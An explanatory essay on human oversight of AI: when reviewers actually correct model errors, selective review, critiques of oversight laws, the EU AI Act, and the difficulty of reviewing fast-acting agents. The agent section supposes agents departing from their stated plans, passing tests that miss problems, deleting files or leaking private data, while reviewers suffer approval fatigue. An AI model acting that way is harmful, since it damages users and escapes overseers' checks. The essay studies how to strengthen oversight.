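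For a person to correct an error, three things have to go right. Gaube and colleagues describe them as the detectability of errors, the overseer's ability to identify them, and interventions that work. If each is a probability that depends on the ones before it, then

$$b = P(\text{detectable}) \times P(\text{recognised}) \times P(\text{corrected})$$

Suppose 75% of a model's errors leave some trace that a person could find, a radiologist recognises half of those, and 80% of her corrections reach the patient's doctor in time. Then *b*, the share of errors corrected in time, is 0.75 × 0.5 × 0.8, or 30%. Because the terms multiply, a hospital can't compensate for a term that is zero by raising the others, so hiring a better radiologist won't help with errors that leave no trace.

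The hospital can also use the formula to decide where to spend money. Making every correction arrive in time would raise *b* only to 37.5%, while training her to recognise 80% of the detectable errors would raise it to 48%. But the hospital also has to monitor *a*, because someone newly trained to look for errors may mistake correct outputs for errors.

Several practical conditions affect these probabilities.

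A radiologist with less than three minutes for each patient may not look closely enough to recognise a plainly visible error. Gaube and colleagues point out that productivity targets can reward people for accepting outputs quickly. A hospital's goals conflict if it buys a model to get through more scans but relies on the same radiologists to check the model's outputs.

A reviewer who has only the model's inputs, and who learned from cases similar to its training data, will tend to make the same mistakes as the model. Reviewers are more useful when they can gather other information, such as by ordering an ultrasound or calling an applicant's employer, or when they form their own view before seeing the model's answer. An explanation from the model is not independent information because it comes from the system under review.

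The overseer must have the authority to change the outcome and be willing to use it. Gaube and colleagues warn that an organisation can make people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the power to prevent it. They also applied their framework to a hiring system with two official overseers and found that dividing responsibility created a risk that neither would feel responsible for stepping in.

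Gaube and colleagues developed their framework from a seminar of researchers from several fields and tried it on four example systems. It is a good checklist for finding a missing condition, but they have not shown that organisations that complete it have fewer accidents.

Their framework also distinguishes oversight of single outputs, such as correcting one report, from oversight of the whole system, such as retraining a model that keeps making the same error. Organisations often fail to connect the two. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde, 2026) reviewed 44 studies of how organisations run machine learning responsibly and found many tools for monitoring models, recording decisions or checking compliance, but few arrangements that required a person to act on their results.

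### Reviewing only some cases

The break-even condition applies to any group of cases, so a hospital can review only the groups where review helps. The 95% model is wrong on 100 of 2,000 X-rays. Suppose the software can pick out 200 unusual X-rays, such as those from a new scanner, that contain 60 of the 100 errors. The model is right on only 70% of these, well below the 86% accuracy above which this radiologist's review stops helping.

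| X-rays reviewed | Errors corrected | Correct outputs spoiled | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 95.0% |
| All 2,000 | 30 | 95 | 91.8% |
| The 200 unusual ones | 18 | 7 | 95.6% |

Reviewing a tenth of the X-rays is now better than reviewing none or all of them. She could also spend ten times as long on each X-ray as she could if she reviewed them all, which might raise both of her rates. The table keeps those rates fixed.

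However, 40 errors remain among the 1,800 X-rays nobody reviews. The hospital should have someone check a small random sample of these, mainly to learn whether the model is still as accurate as before. If errors among them increase, the line between reviewed and unreviewed X-rays is in the wrong place.

There is little direct evidence for selective review. The closest data in the meta-analysis come from three experiments that assigned parts of a task to people or to the model in advance. Their average synergy was positive (*g* = 0.22), but the interval ran from −0.42 to 0.87, which is too wide to establish whether dividing the work this way helps or hurts. Selective review can be expected to help only if the software can identify the risky cases, and that ability is worth testing before anyone relies on it.

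Organisations also tend to overestimate how well their existing arrangements work, according to Vaccaro, quoted in MIT Sloan's *When humans and AI work best together*. The article recommends randomised comparisons of people alone, the model alone and the two together. A hospital testing selective review would add a fourth group for it.

### Policies that assume people can oversee

Governments have often made human review a condition of using an algorithm. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, examined 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents from around the world and found three approaches:

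- Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, or give people rights when such decisions affect them.
- Fourteen emphasise human discretion, so that a judge or social worker can depart from the algorithm.
- Seven require human involvement to be "meaningful".

Green argues that none of these policies reliably protects people. An agency can avoid a restriction on solely automated decisions by having an employee approve each decision without reviewing it. A right to request human review afterwards helps only people who know about it and have the means to use it, and by then the harm may already be done.

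Discretion fails because people often misjudge when to follow a system's output. Judges in several American jurisdictions often overrode recommendations to release defendants, and they often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score. In London, police officers who checked matches from a live facial recognition system judged three times as many to be correct as actually were.

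These people had the authority to overrule the system, and the other conditions help explain why that wasn't enough. A judge can't see at the hearing whether a defendant will be arrested again, so she has little sign that a prediction is wrong, and if she detains him, she never learns whether he would have been. The police officers had a better chance of spotting errors because they could compare two faces, but they still missed them. Green also cites a more encouraging study of a tool that scores reports of child neglect in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Staff there overrode many of the tool's errors, possibly because they screen the calls and so know what the caller reported as well as the score.

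Policies that call for meaningful human involvement come closest to identifying the conditions under which oversight improves outcomes. Under these policies, the overseer should be able to disagree with the algorithm, should understand how it works, and should weigh all the relevant information without relying on its advice. Several recommend explanations to help the overseer understand the algorithm. But an overseer can understand a model completely and still miss its mistakes, as people did when they saw the full formula of a model that priced apartments. None of the policies includes a test for whether a particular arrangement makes human involvement meaningful.

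Green also objects that these policies make flawed algorithms look acceptable. An agency can answer criticism of a tool by pointing to the employee who makes the final decision, and then blame the employee when something goes wrong. Wilson and colleagues describe a similar habit, which they call "humanwashing" by analogy with greenwashing, in which a company mentions a human in the loop to reassure people without showing what that human achieves. They recommend asking whether the person is there to teach the model or to check its decisions, and what evidence there is that she has an effect.

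The meta-analysis found augmentation on average, which supports giving officials algorithmic advice when the alternative is a social worker deciding without it. Someone defending the policies could therefore reply that Green's comparison is too strict. But the policies' stated reason for requiring an official is that she will protect people from the algorithm's errors, and the finding doesn't show that she will. The average quality of decisions can rise even if she misses most of the algorithm's worst ones.

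Green recommends reviewing algorithms before governments use them, rather than letting algorithms decide alone. An agency would have to justify in writing why an algorithm suits the decision at all, and supply evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public would then review the justification, and the agency could not use the algorithm without approval. In terms of the break-even condition, the agency would have to measure *a* and *b* before it relied on them. This is more work than adding a signature to a form, but some agencies would probably learn, before the algorithm affects anyone, that they can't show any benefit.

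### Overseeing agents

AI agents make the conditions for effective oversight harder to meet. An agent carries out many steps by itself, such as searching files, running code and sending messages. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that agents produce more material, and produce it faster, than users can meaningfully review. This material includes the agent's plans, written reasoning, tool choices, tool inputs and final result.

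Suppose an agent takes 300 actions in an hour and a careful check of each takes 30 seconds. Checking them all would take two and a half hours. A user who has one hour can check 120 actions, or 40% of them. If three of the 300 are harmful and she checks at random, she will see about one of the harmful ones on average.

Many agents ask people for permission before they continue. Mitchell and colleagues describe the result as "approval fatigue," in which people approve so many harmless requests that they stop reading them. They also cite research in which experienced software developers trusted an agent's plan to show what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. Both shortcuts save time and often work, but they fail when the agent departs from its plan or the tests miss the problem, which is when someone needs to step in.

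The third condition can also fail because an agent acts too quickly. If it deletes the only copy of a file or sends private data to a stranger, recognising the error a minute later doesn't help. Selective review is more promising here, because an organisation could let the agent read and draft freely but require a person's approval for actions that nobody can undo. If ten of the 300 actions needed approval, checking them carefully would take five minutes. Someone would still have to decide which actions need approval, and some harm comes from a series of steps that each look harmless.

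Mitchell and colleagues want developers to build in pauses at important points and add displays that help users regain their understanding of what the agent is doing. They want employers to rotate reviewers, train them to notice fatigue and give them work that preserves their skills. They draw on decades of research into automation, but this is a position paper, and they don't test whether their proposals improve the review of agents.

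Gaube and colleagues also warn of a feedback loop. Developers often train models on people's responses, so careless approvals could teach an agent that its mistakes were acceptable. Better explanations would not prevent this if nobody had time to read them. Gaube and colleagues accept that people may not be able to monitor a system in real time when several agents interact. In that case, an organisation has to limit what the agents can do or decide not to use them for the task.

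### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design systems it classes as high-risk so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. According to Mitchell and colleagues, overseers must be able to watch for anomalies, stay alert to their tendency to over-rely on the system, interpret, override or disregard its outputs, and intervene. Gaube and colleagues describe the purpose of this oversight as reducing risks that remain after technical safeguards.

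Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of some decisions that rely on AI systems in listed high-risk uses, including credit scoring and hiring. A person can ask the organisation for an explanation if the decision has legal or similarly serious effects on her and she believes it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation must then explain, clearly and meaningfully, the system's role in the decision and the main elements of the decision itself.

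The right in Article 86 applies even if a person made the final decision, so an organisation can't avoid it by adding an employee who approves everything, as it might with a rule about solely automated decisions. Article 86 doesn't require a SHAP chart, and a chart alone would probably not be enough. A rejected loan applicant would need to know how the loan officer used the score as well as how the model calculated it.

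The EU's Digital Omnibus on AI took effect on July 27, 2026, and postponed the duties for high-risk systems, including Article 14, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, July 2026). These duties now apply from December 2, 2027 for the listed uses, such as credit scoring, and from August 2, 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules. Article 86 is in a separate part of the Act that was due to apply from August 2, 2026. The right it grants covers only high-risk systems, so it may have little practical effect before the rules for those systems apply.

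Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires more than human sign-off, and the abilities it lists for overseers overlap with the conditions for effective oversight. But it mostly concerns what overseers are able to do, so a bank could give its loan officers training, a clear display and an override button without anyone knowing whether their overrides make decisions better or worse.

Before December 2027, the bank could measure *a* and *b* by running the model on past loans whose outcomes it knows and having officers who haven't seen the files review the predictions. It would count the correct predictions that officers wrongly overturn and the wrong ones they correct. The test couldn't show how well officers correct the model's rejections of good applicants whom the bank used to turn away, unless the bank lent to some of them.
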